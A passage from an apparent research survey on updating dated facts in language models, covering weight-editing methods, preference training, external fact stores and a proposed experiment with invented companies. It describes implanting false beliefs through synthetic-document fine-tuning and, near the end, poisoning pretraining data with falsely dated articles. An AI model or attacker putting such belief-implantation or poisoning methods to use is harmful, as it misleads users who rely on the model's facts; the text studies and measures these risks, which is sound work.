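METO, Yin and colleagues' partial remedy, edits the old and new facts together, each with its time period, and also trains the model to produce the period. For example, after "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from", the target is "2017 to 2021". METO raised the historical score to at most 0.303, but it lowered MEMIT's accuracy on new facts.

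### One edit for several dates

*PRISM Edit* builds on the observation that, in an unedited model, a subject's name retrieves much the same information whatever the date, and later layers use the date to select an answer. PRISM therefore searches for a single value that works for prompts with a new date, an old date and no date. It minimizes the sum of the losses on these three prompts, counting the old-date and no-date losses double.

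An edited LLaMA-3-8B seems to use the date in a question to choose which version of a fact to give. When the researchers blocked attention from the prompt's last token to the date in layers 2 to 8, the share of facts for which the model answered both dated questions correctly fell from 74% to 23%, while its accuracy on undated questions stayed at 76%.

The next table compares methods on 1,000 real changes from Wikidata. A fact counts only if the model wrote the right name for both the old date and the new one.

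| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.038 | 0.067 | 0.477 |
| GPT-J | 0.276 | 0.953 | 0.977 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.040 | 0.194 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.022 | 0.192 | 0.412 |

AlphaEdit's 0.953 on GPT-J is surprising if edits at this site cannot distinguish dates. The values it wrote for the two dates may have merged into one that served both, which is what PRISM is designed to find. But AlphaEdit kept very little history in GPT-2 XL, so a result on one model is a poor guide to another. Even on GPT-J, AlphaEdit answered only 48% of undated questions with the new fact, compared with 91% for PRISM, which trains on such questions.

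The edits themselves supplied much of the history that appears to be preserved, so these scores do not measure how well an old fact survives by itself. Methods with no built-in treatment of time received the old and new facts as two separate edits, and PRISM's objective also includes the old answer. The unedited LLaMA-3-8B got only 15.7% of the old-date questions right, and PRISM raised this to 60.8%.

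### Training on both facts and then on preferences

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) report much higher scores on AToKe in *Style-Debiased DPO*, and they also teach the model both the old and the new fact. For each of 8,819 changes, they wrote four sentences, stating each fact once with an explicit period and once with a relative term such as "previous". They had each sentence paraphrased ten times, added questions and answers, and continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting text.

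The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same question and makes one more probable relative to the other. The preferred response was the reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer. But a judge model classified 85.2% of the rejected responses as factually correct and different from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO would train the model against these correct answers as well as the wrong ones.

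Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore reverse the preference when the rejected response is right. Let $\Delta$ be how far training has increased the log-probability of the reference answer relative to the rejected one, and $p$ the share of pairs in which the rejected response is wrong. The loss for a pair is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong} \\ -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\log \sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if it is right} \end{cases}$$

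where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves. With $p = 0.148$, the weight on the reversed pairs is about 0.174. In 1,000 pairs, 148 push towards the style of the reference answers at full strength, and 852 push away from it at 0.174, which also adds up to 148. The pressure on style cancels, at least at the start of training and if the style difference is similar in every pair. The pressure to correct factual errors remains.

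| Stage | New fact, period given | New fact, "current" | Old fact, period given | Old fact, "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.038 | 0.011 | 0.179 | 0.115 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.974 |
| Then ordinary DPO | 0.608 | 0.633 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.954 | 0.998 |

When the question stated the period, the historical score rose from 0.782 to 0.954 in the last stage. The best direct edit on AToKe reached 0.303, but it used GPT-J and a different procedure. The larger difference is that Yamamoto and Kawahara's training data contained the old facts and questions about them. They point out that their score measures whether a model produces the fact for the period in the question, not whether it retains an old fact after learning a new one.

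The comparison within the experiment is fairer because every stage used the same facts. Continued pretraining accounts for most of the historical gain, from 0.179 to 0.782. The reversed preferences then helped the model choose between two facts it had mostly stored already. The results come from one training run per method, though the ranking was the same on Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B.

For Tarvold, this approach would need sentences about both Petrie's period and Haddad's. A developer who has only the 2025 article would first have to get the history from older documents or from the model.

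Preference training can also teach a model to reject answers that were once correct. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) teach models about invented events from 2030 to 2035. When a fact about an existing person or place changes, their training pairs can include the outdated answer as a rejected response, alongside made-up answers and needless refusals. Rejecting the outdated answer makes sense for "Who is the chief executive?", but "Petrie" should be the preferred response to "Who was the chief executive in 2020?" Pairs that cover only the present don't train the model to distinguish the two questions.

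### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of documents, written by another model, that all treat a new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant false facts, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true. A language model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a tag in front of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

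#### How deep the new belief goes

Slocum and colleagues checked whether the model repeated the claim, and also tested it in several other ways. They had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, all of which depend on the oven temperature. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. Another model argued with it over four turns. Finally, they trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

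Models that had only read the claim in a system prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, although its task was harder than usual because the researchers had to split the long description into many one-sentence edits. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that mostly held up, except when the claim was absurd. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

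#### Credible documents and consistent ones

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents, starting from a poor set. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly strengthened belief a lot, while making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect. Changing the people and institutions from famous to fictional, or removing them, made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

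This result is compatible with the evidence that models can learn to rely on source labels, because those experiments set two sources against each other and gave the model evidence about which one was right. Here, every synthetic document agreed with the others, and the researchers changed the credibility of all of them together. The result suggests that a famous name adds little when the documents all agree. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would believe a trusted source over documents that contradict it.

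#### The amount of text

Belief in the implanted fact typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well. Varying the documents made little difference when the model was asked about the fact directly, but it helped the model apply the fact in less closely related tasks.

More recently, in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used similar quantities. They trained 25 comparison models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They trained their main model on 200 to 500 documents for each of thousands of facts, and placed a statement of the fact before each document so that the model would learn to accept any fact in that position in a prompt. The comparison models lost some of their ability to distinguish real people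 and places from invented ones, which the main model largely avoided.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, for a single fact. Yamamoto and Kawahara's continued pretraining used 19.7 million tokens for 8,819 changes, or roughly 2,200 tokens per change. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested the model with direct questions of a kind covered in training, whereas Slocum and colleagues wanted the model to keep a false belief when challenged with arguments. An ordinary update about a chief executive probably needs far less text than the baking temperature did, but both amounts are still well above the length of one news article.

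#### What happens to the old fact

The documents about cakes present 450°F as the standard and don't mention that bakers changed from 350°F, which makes the edit a correction. After training, the probes tended to classify the original fact as false.

To teach a model that a fact changed, the description and the documents would both have to say when each version was true. To be consistent, the documents would have to agree on the whole history. If half of them said that Haddad had always run Tarvold and the rest said that he took over from Petrie, the model would learn two incompatible accounts of 2020. Slocum and colleagues compared implanted facts with the true ones they replaced, so their results can't show how well a model would learn such a history.

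### Storing dated facts and supplying a clock

*Engram Injection* tries to make a model store when each fact became true and work out which one applies now. In its example, a user first prefers Boston and later Seattle. The system trains such facts into a low-rank adapter on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The question contains no date. Instead, the current time reaches the model as 31 numbers, which adjust the activations $h$ in every layer except the last:

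$$h' = h + \alpha(\gamma \odot h + \beta)$$

The clock determines $\gamma$ and $\beta$, training sets the strength $\alpha$, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The multiplication is there because most of the clock's numbers are sines and cosines, and

$$\sin(a-b) = \sin a \cos b - \cos a \sin b$$

If $a$ is the current time and $b$ is the time of the fact, products of their sines and cosines give the time elapsed between them. The model can use this only if it has stored something about $b$.

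The adapter recalled 92 of 100 facts, but its high preference scores came only from comparing the probabilities of two given answers. When the model wrote its own answers for times used in training, both answers were correct by a simple text match in 64%, 56% and 0% of pairs in three runs.

The strictest test used an elapsed time that was absent from training. The researchers retrained the adapters without any questions asked between five and nine days after a fact was recorded, then asked about facts that were exactly seven days old. The test had 62 pairs of questions, each with one from before a change and one from after it, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

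| System | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Adapter with the clock described above | 0 of 62 |
| Adapter with a clock that only adds to activations | 0 of 62 |
| Full dated history in the prompt | 59 of 62 |
| Four retrieved dated records in the prompt | 62 of 62 |

The adapters had already learned these facts, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a complete failure. Stopping or shuffling the clock also gave 0 of 62, so the test can't show whether the adapters used the clock at all. The researchers tested only one excluded age and kept the order tag fixed, although in training it had varied with the order of the facts. The failure may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Still, the experiment gives clear reason not to treat a good preference margin at familiar dates as proof that a model has learned when a fact applies.

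For the two systems with records in the prompt, a program first removed every record written after the date of the question. In an earlier test at trained times, the system given the full history got both answers right for 25% of pairs without this filter and 89% with it. The retrieval system rose from 9% to 88%. Much of these systems' advantage over the adapters seems to come from ordinary code comparing the dates.

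### Revising a store of facts outside the model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, leave the weights alone and revise an external store whenever a new document arrives. Their system, ERASE, keeps short statements, each with a list of dates on which a document showed it to be true or false. When an article comes in, ERASE does the following:

1. It retrieves the stored statements most similar to the article.
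2. A language model decides whether the article supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it unaffected.
3. ERASE adds "true" or "false" and the article's date to the statements that the article supports or contradicts. It may instead rewrite a contradicted statement so that it becomes true.
4. It extracts new statements from the article and adds them.

For Tarvold, the store would contain an entry for Petrie as chief executive, marked "true" on the date of each of the sixteen old articles. The 2025 article would add "false, March 2025" to that entry and create a new entry for Haddad. Someone could still look up who ran the company in 2020.

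Rewriting, however, loses this information. If ERASE changes "Petrie is chief executive" to "Haddad is chief executive", the new entry replaces the old one and its list of dates begins in March 2025. Updating an external store, like editing a model's weights, preserves history only if the update method keeps the earlier fact.

The researchers tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles in chronological order, using multiple-choice questions whose options included past and future answers. ERASE improved accuracy over ordinary retrieval on both the news articles and simple invented conversations, by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and 6 to 10 points with Llama-3-8B. It did not consistently help when an update required several steps of reasoning, such as inferring that a person who changes jobs also gets new colleagues.

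They also tested recall of the history by repeating the questions about the first date after all the articles had arrived. Mixtral's accuracy on these questions fell from 85.9% to 64.8% with ERASE, and from 85.1% to 58.2% with ordinary retrieval, which deletes nothing. Keeping every old document evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will find the right one among the newer ones.

Adding a document to ERASE took about 42,000 tokens in the conversation test, about 25 times the 1,700 needed to answer a question. That is reasonable if people ask about a fact far more often than it changes. Revising the store also avoids the many training steps that a weight update can need, and a person can read each entry and undo a mistake.

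The dates in the store are publication dates, so adding "false, March 2025" to Petrie's entry doesn't record that she left in September 2023. If the 2025 article were a correction explaining that Petrie had never been chief executive, the same entry would be wrong about 2020. ERASE would have to change the earlier "true" marks to fix this, but its update rule only adds a new mark.

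## An experiment with one reliable update

Nobody appears to have published a study in which one later, reliable training document contradicts many older ones. The closest natural case is an official correction, such as a corrigendum, a notice the European Union issues to correct a mistake in a published law. One corrigendum to the French version of a directive, for example, changed the minimum time for keeping certain records from one year to two.

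Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, asked five models 59 questions about passages like this one, without showing them any documents. The models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version in 57% of their answers. In the other 127 answers, they gave the erroneous version 45% of the time. This nearly even split is little evidence of how models weigh a correction, because the corrections may not have been in their training data. Gracia searched a public collection of EU law used for training and found no corrigenda. Of the 2,082 passages the search could check, 95.5% still contained the error.

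When Gracia put both versions in the prompt, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time. This rose to 93% when labels gave the date of each version and identified the corrigendum. Gracia did not test such labels in training data. Doing so would require an experiment in which the researchers control every copy of every document. This section proposes one, and most of its parts come from studies that tested them separately.

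### The design

The experiment uses several thousand invented companies, such as Tarvold Pumps. Each has an earlier chief executive, A, and a later one, B. The names should be absent from the model's existing training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) took a similar precaution with invented people, discarding any name that occurred in a copy of GPT-2's training text. All the documents are short news articles with a publication date at the top and a source label. They share one set of templates, so neither name benefits from a more formal style.

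The companies are split into two groups, as in the volume-number test. For the teaching companies, the training data contains conflicting articles and questions with answers. The answer to an undated question is the name in the latest article from a reliable source. For the test companies, the training data contains only articles, N naming A and one naming B. To answer questions about the test companies correctly, a model has to apply what it learned from the teaching companies.

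| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Older articles naming A (N) | 1, 4, 16 or 64 |
| Dates | B's article is the latest, or the earliest |
| Reliable source label | On B's article only, on A's articles only, or on all |
| Place of B's article in training | Near the start, at random, or at the end |
| Date rule | Taught, or not taught |

The factors in the first four rows can vary between companies within a single training run. They give 72 combinations, so the experiment needs 3,600 test companies to have 50 for each combination. The factor in the last row needs separate runs. Both kinds of run should teach the model which source is reliable, using questions about companies whose chief executive never changed, but only one kind also teaches it to prefer later dates.

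The design needs to remove a side effect of N. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often a name had appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model acquired or kept updated knowledge about it. Sixty-four articles about Joan Petrie would also make Tarvold Pumps more familiar, which might make it easier for the model to learn about Samir Haddad. Every test company should therefore have 65 articles, including extra ones about factories or products that don't name the chief executive. That comes to 234,000 articles of 100 tokens each, or about 23 million tokens, which is similar to the amount of text that Slocum and colleagues used for one false fact.

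#### What to measure

The main measure is the preference margin on undated questions. The researchers should also ask the model dated questions, such as who ran the company in 2020 and in March 2025, and read its written answers in full. In *Engram Injection*, a simple text search for the expected names counted 11 of 62 pairs of answers as correct for each type of adapter, but a review of the complete answers found that none of those pairs were correct. In some responses, the model gave the right value but also denied knowing it or listed conflicting versions.

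Another set of questions depends on B without asking for the name. If other articles say that Petrie lives in Bristol and Haddad in Leeds, one question could be where Tarvold's chief executive lives. Li and Goyal (2025) likewise use direct questions to test whether a model has memorized an update and indirect questions to test whether the model can reason with the update.

A model can prefer a corrected fact in direct comparisons but fail to use it in another task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models first learned false capital cities and then trained on the true ones. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the models again preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons after this correction. But in a game that relied on the same facts, they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct.

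### Sixteen articles against one

If the model only reproduces how often each name appears, the margin for N = 16 is again ln(1/16), or about −2.8, with Haddad at 6%. The margin is 0 for N = 1, −1.4 for N = 4 and −4.2 for N = 64.

The margin ignores any probability the model gives to other names, so the researchers should record that probability too. Krestnikov found that it can be large in small models. In a model with 3.5 million parameters trained on error-free arithmetic, solutions the model had never seen still received about a third of the probability it assigned across a set of possible solutions.

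A date or source label could make the single article count for more without making it decisive. If it counts as much as $w$ ordinary articles, the prediction becomes

$$P(B) = \frac{w}{w+N}, \qquad m = \ln w - \ln N$$

Suppose a reliable label makes an article count as much as three unlabeled ones. Haddad then gets 75% against one older article but only 16% against sixteen, which leaves the margin at −1.7. The same label would look decisive with one older article and weak with sixteen. The earlier experiments with source labels were all closer to the one-article case.

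The main reason to vary N is to distinguish two possibilities. If the label or date only adds weight, the margin falls by about 1.4 each time N is multiplied by four. If the model has learned that the latest article overrides earlier ones, the margin should hardly depend on N.

The next table gives the answers that five simple rules predict for N = 16 when Haddad's article comes last in training and is the only one labeled reliable. Swapping the dates gives that article an earlier date than all sixteen articles about Petrie and changes nothing else.

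| Rule | Haddad's article latest | Dates swapped | Another change that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Petrie | Petrie | Add more than 15 articles naming Haddad |
| Last trained wins | Haddad | Haddad | Move Haddad's article to the start |
| Rarest wins | Haddad | Haddad | Add more than 15 articles naming Haddad |
| Trusted source wins | Haddad | Haddad | Put the reliable label on Petrie's articles instead |
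| Latest date wins | Haddad | Petrie | None of the above |

Before the dates are swapped, four of the five rules give the answer "Haddad". A researcher who tested only that case and got the right answer could not tell whether the model had used the date. After the swap, only the latest-date rule's answer changes.

A real model may follow a mixture of these rules, so the size of the change matters as well as the answer. The effect of the dates is

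$$E = m_{\text{B latest}} - m_{\text{B earliest}}$$

averaged over many companies. If the margin is −1.0 with Haddad's article latest and −4.5 after the swap, the model names Petrie both times, but the dates still shifted the margin by 3.5.

### When the newest answer is also the rarest

The only article about Haddad is the newest, and his name appears least often. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied what models learn when the newest answer is always also the least frequent. They trained small models, with 26 million parameters, on an artificial language. Each text assigned values to several items and ended with a question about one of them. For that item, an old value appeared between 3 and 16 times, followed by a new value that appeared once. The correct answer was the new value.

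A model could get every training example right by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest. The values changed from text to text, so the model had to read the answer from the prompt instead of memorizing it. Liao and Liang varied the number of repeats and the distance between the new value and the question, using five settings for each. They trained three models for each combination, 75 in all, and every one was at least 99.9% accurate.

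To separate the two rules, they edited the texts, keeping the first mention of the old value and changing all the others to the new value. In the Tarvold example, a text with three mentions of Petrie followed by one of Haddad would now have one mention of Petrie followed by three of Haddad. The last value is still Haddad, so the correct answer stays the same, but Petrie is now the rarer value. If a model favors rarer values, the edit should raise the log-probability of Petrie relative to Haddad. If it favors repeated values, the edit should lower it.

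The edit moved the models towards the rarer value in 48% of texts when the old value had appeared three times in training, 96% when it had appeared twelve times, and 88% when it had appeared sixteen times. This measure records only the direction of the shift, so the models may have switched their answers less often. Still, the results suggest that many of these accurate models relied at least partly on rarity.

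In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share differed by more than 30 percentage points between models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training examples. In the combination with the widest gap, the shares were 10%, 48% and 98%. Liao and Liang explain that both rules produce the same loss on every training text, so training does not favor either one.

The results also depended on when the models were measured. Many models first learned to copy whichever value was a certain distance from the end of the text. They typically took several thousand steps to move on to matching the item in the question with three repeats, but only about 400 with twelve or sixteen. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last measurement before this transition would have suggested the opposite of a rarity rule, although the model could not yet do the task properly.

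These results concern the order of values in a prompt, and the artificial language has no dates. Ordinary training on articles is also unlikely to produce a rarity rule, because next-token loss rewards giving common names a higher probability. But the teaching questions could produce one. If every company in them has many older articles and one newer one, "choose the rarest name" fits the answers just as well as "choose the latest".

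The teaching data should therefore include some companies whose newer name appears more often than the older one, and others whose two names appear equally often. A model that chose the rarest name would then get many answers wrong. It would also be worth running a second version in which the newer name is always the rarest. Liao and Liang could not make this comparison because the two rules never disagreed during training in any version of their task.

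The date swap then tests which rule the model learned. It leaves Haddad as the rarest name but makes Petrie's articles the latest, so a model that uses rarity will still answer Haddad, while one that uses dates will switch to Petrie. Because Liao and Liang's models differed so much, the researchers should repeat every run with several random seeds and report each result separately.

### Whether the new name was stored at all

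If the model answers Petrie, it may have learned nothing from the single article. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured the small effect of seeing a document once. Its researchers repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of a 1-billion-parameter model, but replaced a few documents with new ones. For each pair of similar documents, a coin toss decided which one the model saw. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token compared with its unseen partner.

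If a two-token name gained only that average amount, its probability would rise by less than 5% of its starting value, which would be negligible against a margin of −2.8. But a name could gain much more than the average token, and fine-tuning on a small collection is likely to have a larger effect than training on one document among 50 billion tokens. In the same study, the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 per token with 32 copies.

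Comparing the model before and after training would not be a good enough test. Papers from the research site arXiv that the model had never seen gained 0.0421 per token just because the model had trained on other arXiv papers, more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. Training on thousands of articles about chief executives could similarly make any plausible name more likely.

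The solution is to adapt the coin toss to names. The researchers choose two possible successors for each company, say Haddad and Nina Brandt, and randomly pick one for the article. They also train a twin model on the same data with that article replaced by an unrelated one. If $G$ is how much higher a name's log-probability is in the main model than in the twin, then

$$\text{storage effect} = G(\text{name in the article}) - G(\text{other name})$$

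In the original study, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of one exposure, but a single document usually could not be identified reliably. The storage effect is therefore worth reporting as an average over companies rather than for each company.

Another group of companies should have no older articles at all. If the model can't name Haddad even when nothing contradicts his article, the sixteen articles about Petrie are not the main problem. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* suggests that such failures may be common in pretraining. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters reliably learned the facts in a text only once versions of that text made up roughly 0.003% of its training data, which would be 3 million tokens in a run of 100 billion.

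#### Facts that the question fails to retrieve

A model can also store a fact but be unable to produce it in the form a question requires. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested models on facts they had seen only as plain statements. The models never produced the right answer when asked for these facts in the form of a list. When 5% of the other facts in training had appeared in various forms of request, the score rose to 38%. When those 5% had appeared in extra paraphrased statements instead, the score was only 0.3%.

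The runs without the date rule also need practice questions. Otherwise, a model taught the rule might do better only because it had learned how to answer questions about chief executives. Hossain and colleagues' filter, which checks whether a dated question makes the new name plausible, can then help separate facts that are stored but not preferred from those that are missing.

### Repeating or rewording the article

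Adding copies of the article about Haddad would help the model store it, but would also increase his share under the counting rule. Against sixteen older articles, four copies give Haddad 20% and sixteen give him 50%. The margin would have to rise above these levels to show that anything besides counting affects the result.

The researchers should compare exact copies with paraphrases that have the same date and source. Earlier findings on paraphrases conflict, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) offers some reasons. Exact copies improved performance for up to about 20 exposures, after which it fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40. Larger batches removed most of the paraphrases' advantage for general performance. Paraphrases helped only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and were slightly harmful at 1 billion, so results from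 a small model could be misleading about whether paraphrasing helps.

Paraphrases may matter more for inferences than for direct questions. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models on repeated statements and others on 24 varied examples, then asked questions that required using the facts, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. Models trained on repeated statements often stated the fact but failed to answer the question. Counting such responses as correct raised accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points for these models, and by 3 to 4 points for those trained on varied examples.

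The varied examples included questions about the fact and consequences of it, not just rewordings of one article. But a narrower set, with only prompts to recall or rephrase the fact, also reduced the gap from 27 to 5 points.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that later training data had a large effect on how well models remembered an earlier fact. After training on ten more facts, models answered about 8 to 9% of questions on the original fact correctly when the later facts were presented as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% when they were presented as varied examples. The form of the original fact made no clear difference. The proposed experiment therefore has to use the same training text after Haddad's article in every condition.

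### Corrections and unfamiliar dates

Half of the single articles could report a change and half a correction. The margin for a question about 2020 should then be negative after a change and positive after a correction. A model that only attaches Haddad's name to the latest date would fail on the corrections, while one that replaces Petrie everywhere would fail on the changes.

*Negation Neglect* describes how models tend to learn a false claim from documents that explicitly say it is false. A correction stating that Petrie was never chief executive might therefore strengthen the link between her name and the job. One version of the correction should mention her, and another should say only that Haddad has run the company since 2018. If the model does better with the second version, part of the problem is negation rather than dates.

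The last control uses dates later than any in the teaching data, to check that the model has learned more than which years to rely on. If the teaching articles run from 2005 to 2025, the sixteen older articles for some test companies would be from 2027 and the newer one from 2029. A model that had learned to compare dates should still choose the newer article, and should change its answer when the researchers swap the dates.

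### What the results would mean for editing

Four patterns would suggest different ways of updating a model. The table shows the expected answers for the companies where a reliable later article reports a change.

| Result | No older articles | Sixteen older articles, asked about March 2025 | Sixteen older articles, undated question | Undated question, dates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dated document suffices | Haddad | Haddad | Haddad | Petrie |
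| Stored but not preferred | Haddad | Haddad | Petrie | Petrie |
| Not stored | Another name | Petrie | Petrie | Petrie |
| Source followed, date ignored | Haddad | Haddad | Haddad | Haddad |

If one dated document suffices, developers could teach the date rule once and then update facts by adding ordinary articles to later training. This would take far fewer documents than the 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic ones per fact used in *What happens when you train models on false facts*. It would also preserve the older fact, provided that the model still names Petrie when asked about 2020. But a success in fine-tuning would have to be repeated in a large, shuffled pretraining run, where a single article affects the model much less.

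If the model stores Haddad's name but doesn't prefer it, training it on more articles about him is inefficient. The developer could instead add dates to questions, train the model on undated questions about other facts, or end training with recent records in order, as Zhao and Zhu did. Any of these could improve answers about many facts at once, because the problem is how the model interprets questions about the present.

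If the name isn't stored, teaching the model about dates can't help with that fact. The developer would need more copies or paraphrases of the article, a direct edit to the weights, or an external store that supplies the article when someone asks.

A model that follows the source and ignores the date would pass the simplest version of the experiment, so a pass could be mistaken for evidence that the model uses dates. The edit would work only while the trusted source had published a single article about Tarvold. Once that source reported Haddad's own departure, both articles would carry the label, and the model could not use it to choose between them. The model would also choose an old article from a trusted source over a correct new one from an ordinary newspaper.

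The results may change with N. If Haddad wins against one or four articles but loses against sixteen, the date and source probably add weight to his article but don't decide the outcome on their own. The equation for $w$ would then give a rough idea of how many copies a developer needs.

### The cost of success

If one later document can outweigh sixty-four earlier ones, one false document with a later date can too. Well-documented facts currently have some protection, because under simple counting an attacker would have to produce about as many false articles as there are old ones. A model that learned to prefer the latest date would lose much of that protection.

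Outsiders can plausibly get text into training data by posting in public discussion areas on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is a feasible way to insert harmful text on a large scale, even after developers filter the pages they collect. *KEPo* (2026) shows that false statements presented as recent updates can already mislead systems that retrieve documents.

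A false fact may also be hard to remove. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), a model trained on false statements kept naming Marseille as the capital of France even after further training on such data had made its writing less coherent. Later training on the truth can also correct a model's direct answers without fully correcting the decisions that depend on them, as the game with capital cities showed.

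Developers could reduce the risk by checking the date printed in a document against the date the document was collected. A page collected in June 2025 cannot have been published in 2027, so this check would catch some false dates. It would not catch an old or invented story that someone posts today under today's date. To guard against those stories, the model or the developer also needs a reason to trust the source.

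The proposed experiment already includes this kind of attack. For a third of the test companies, only Petrie's articles have the reliable label, so the right answer is Petrie. For half of those companies, the unreliable article about Haddad has the latest date. If models that learned the date rule name Haddad more often in these cases than models that didn't learn it, the difference measures how much teaching the rule increased the danger from false dates.
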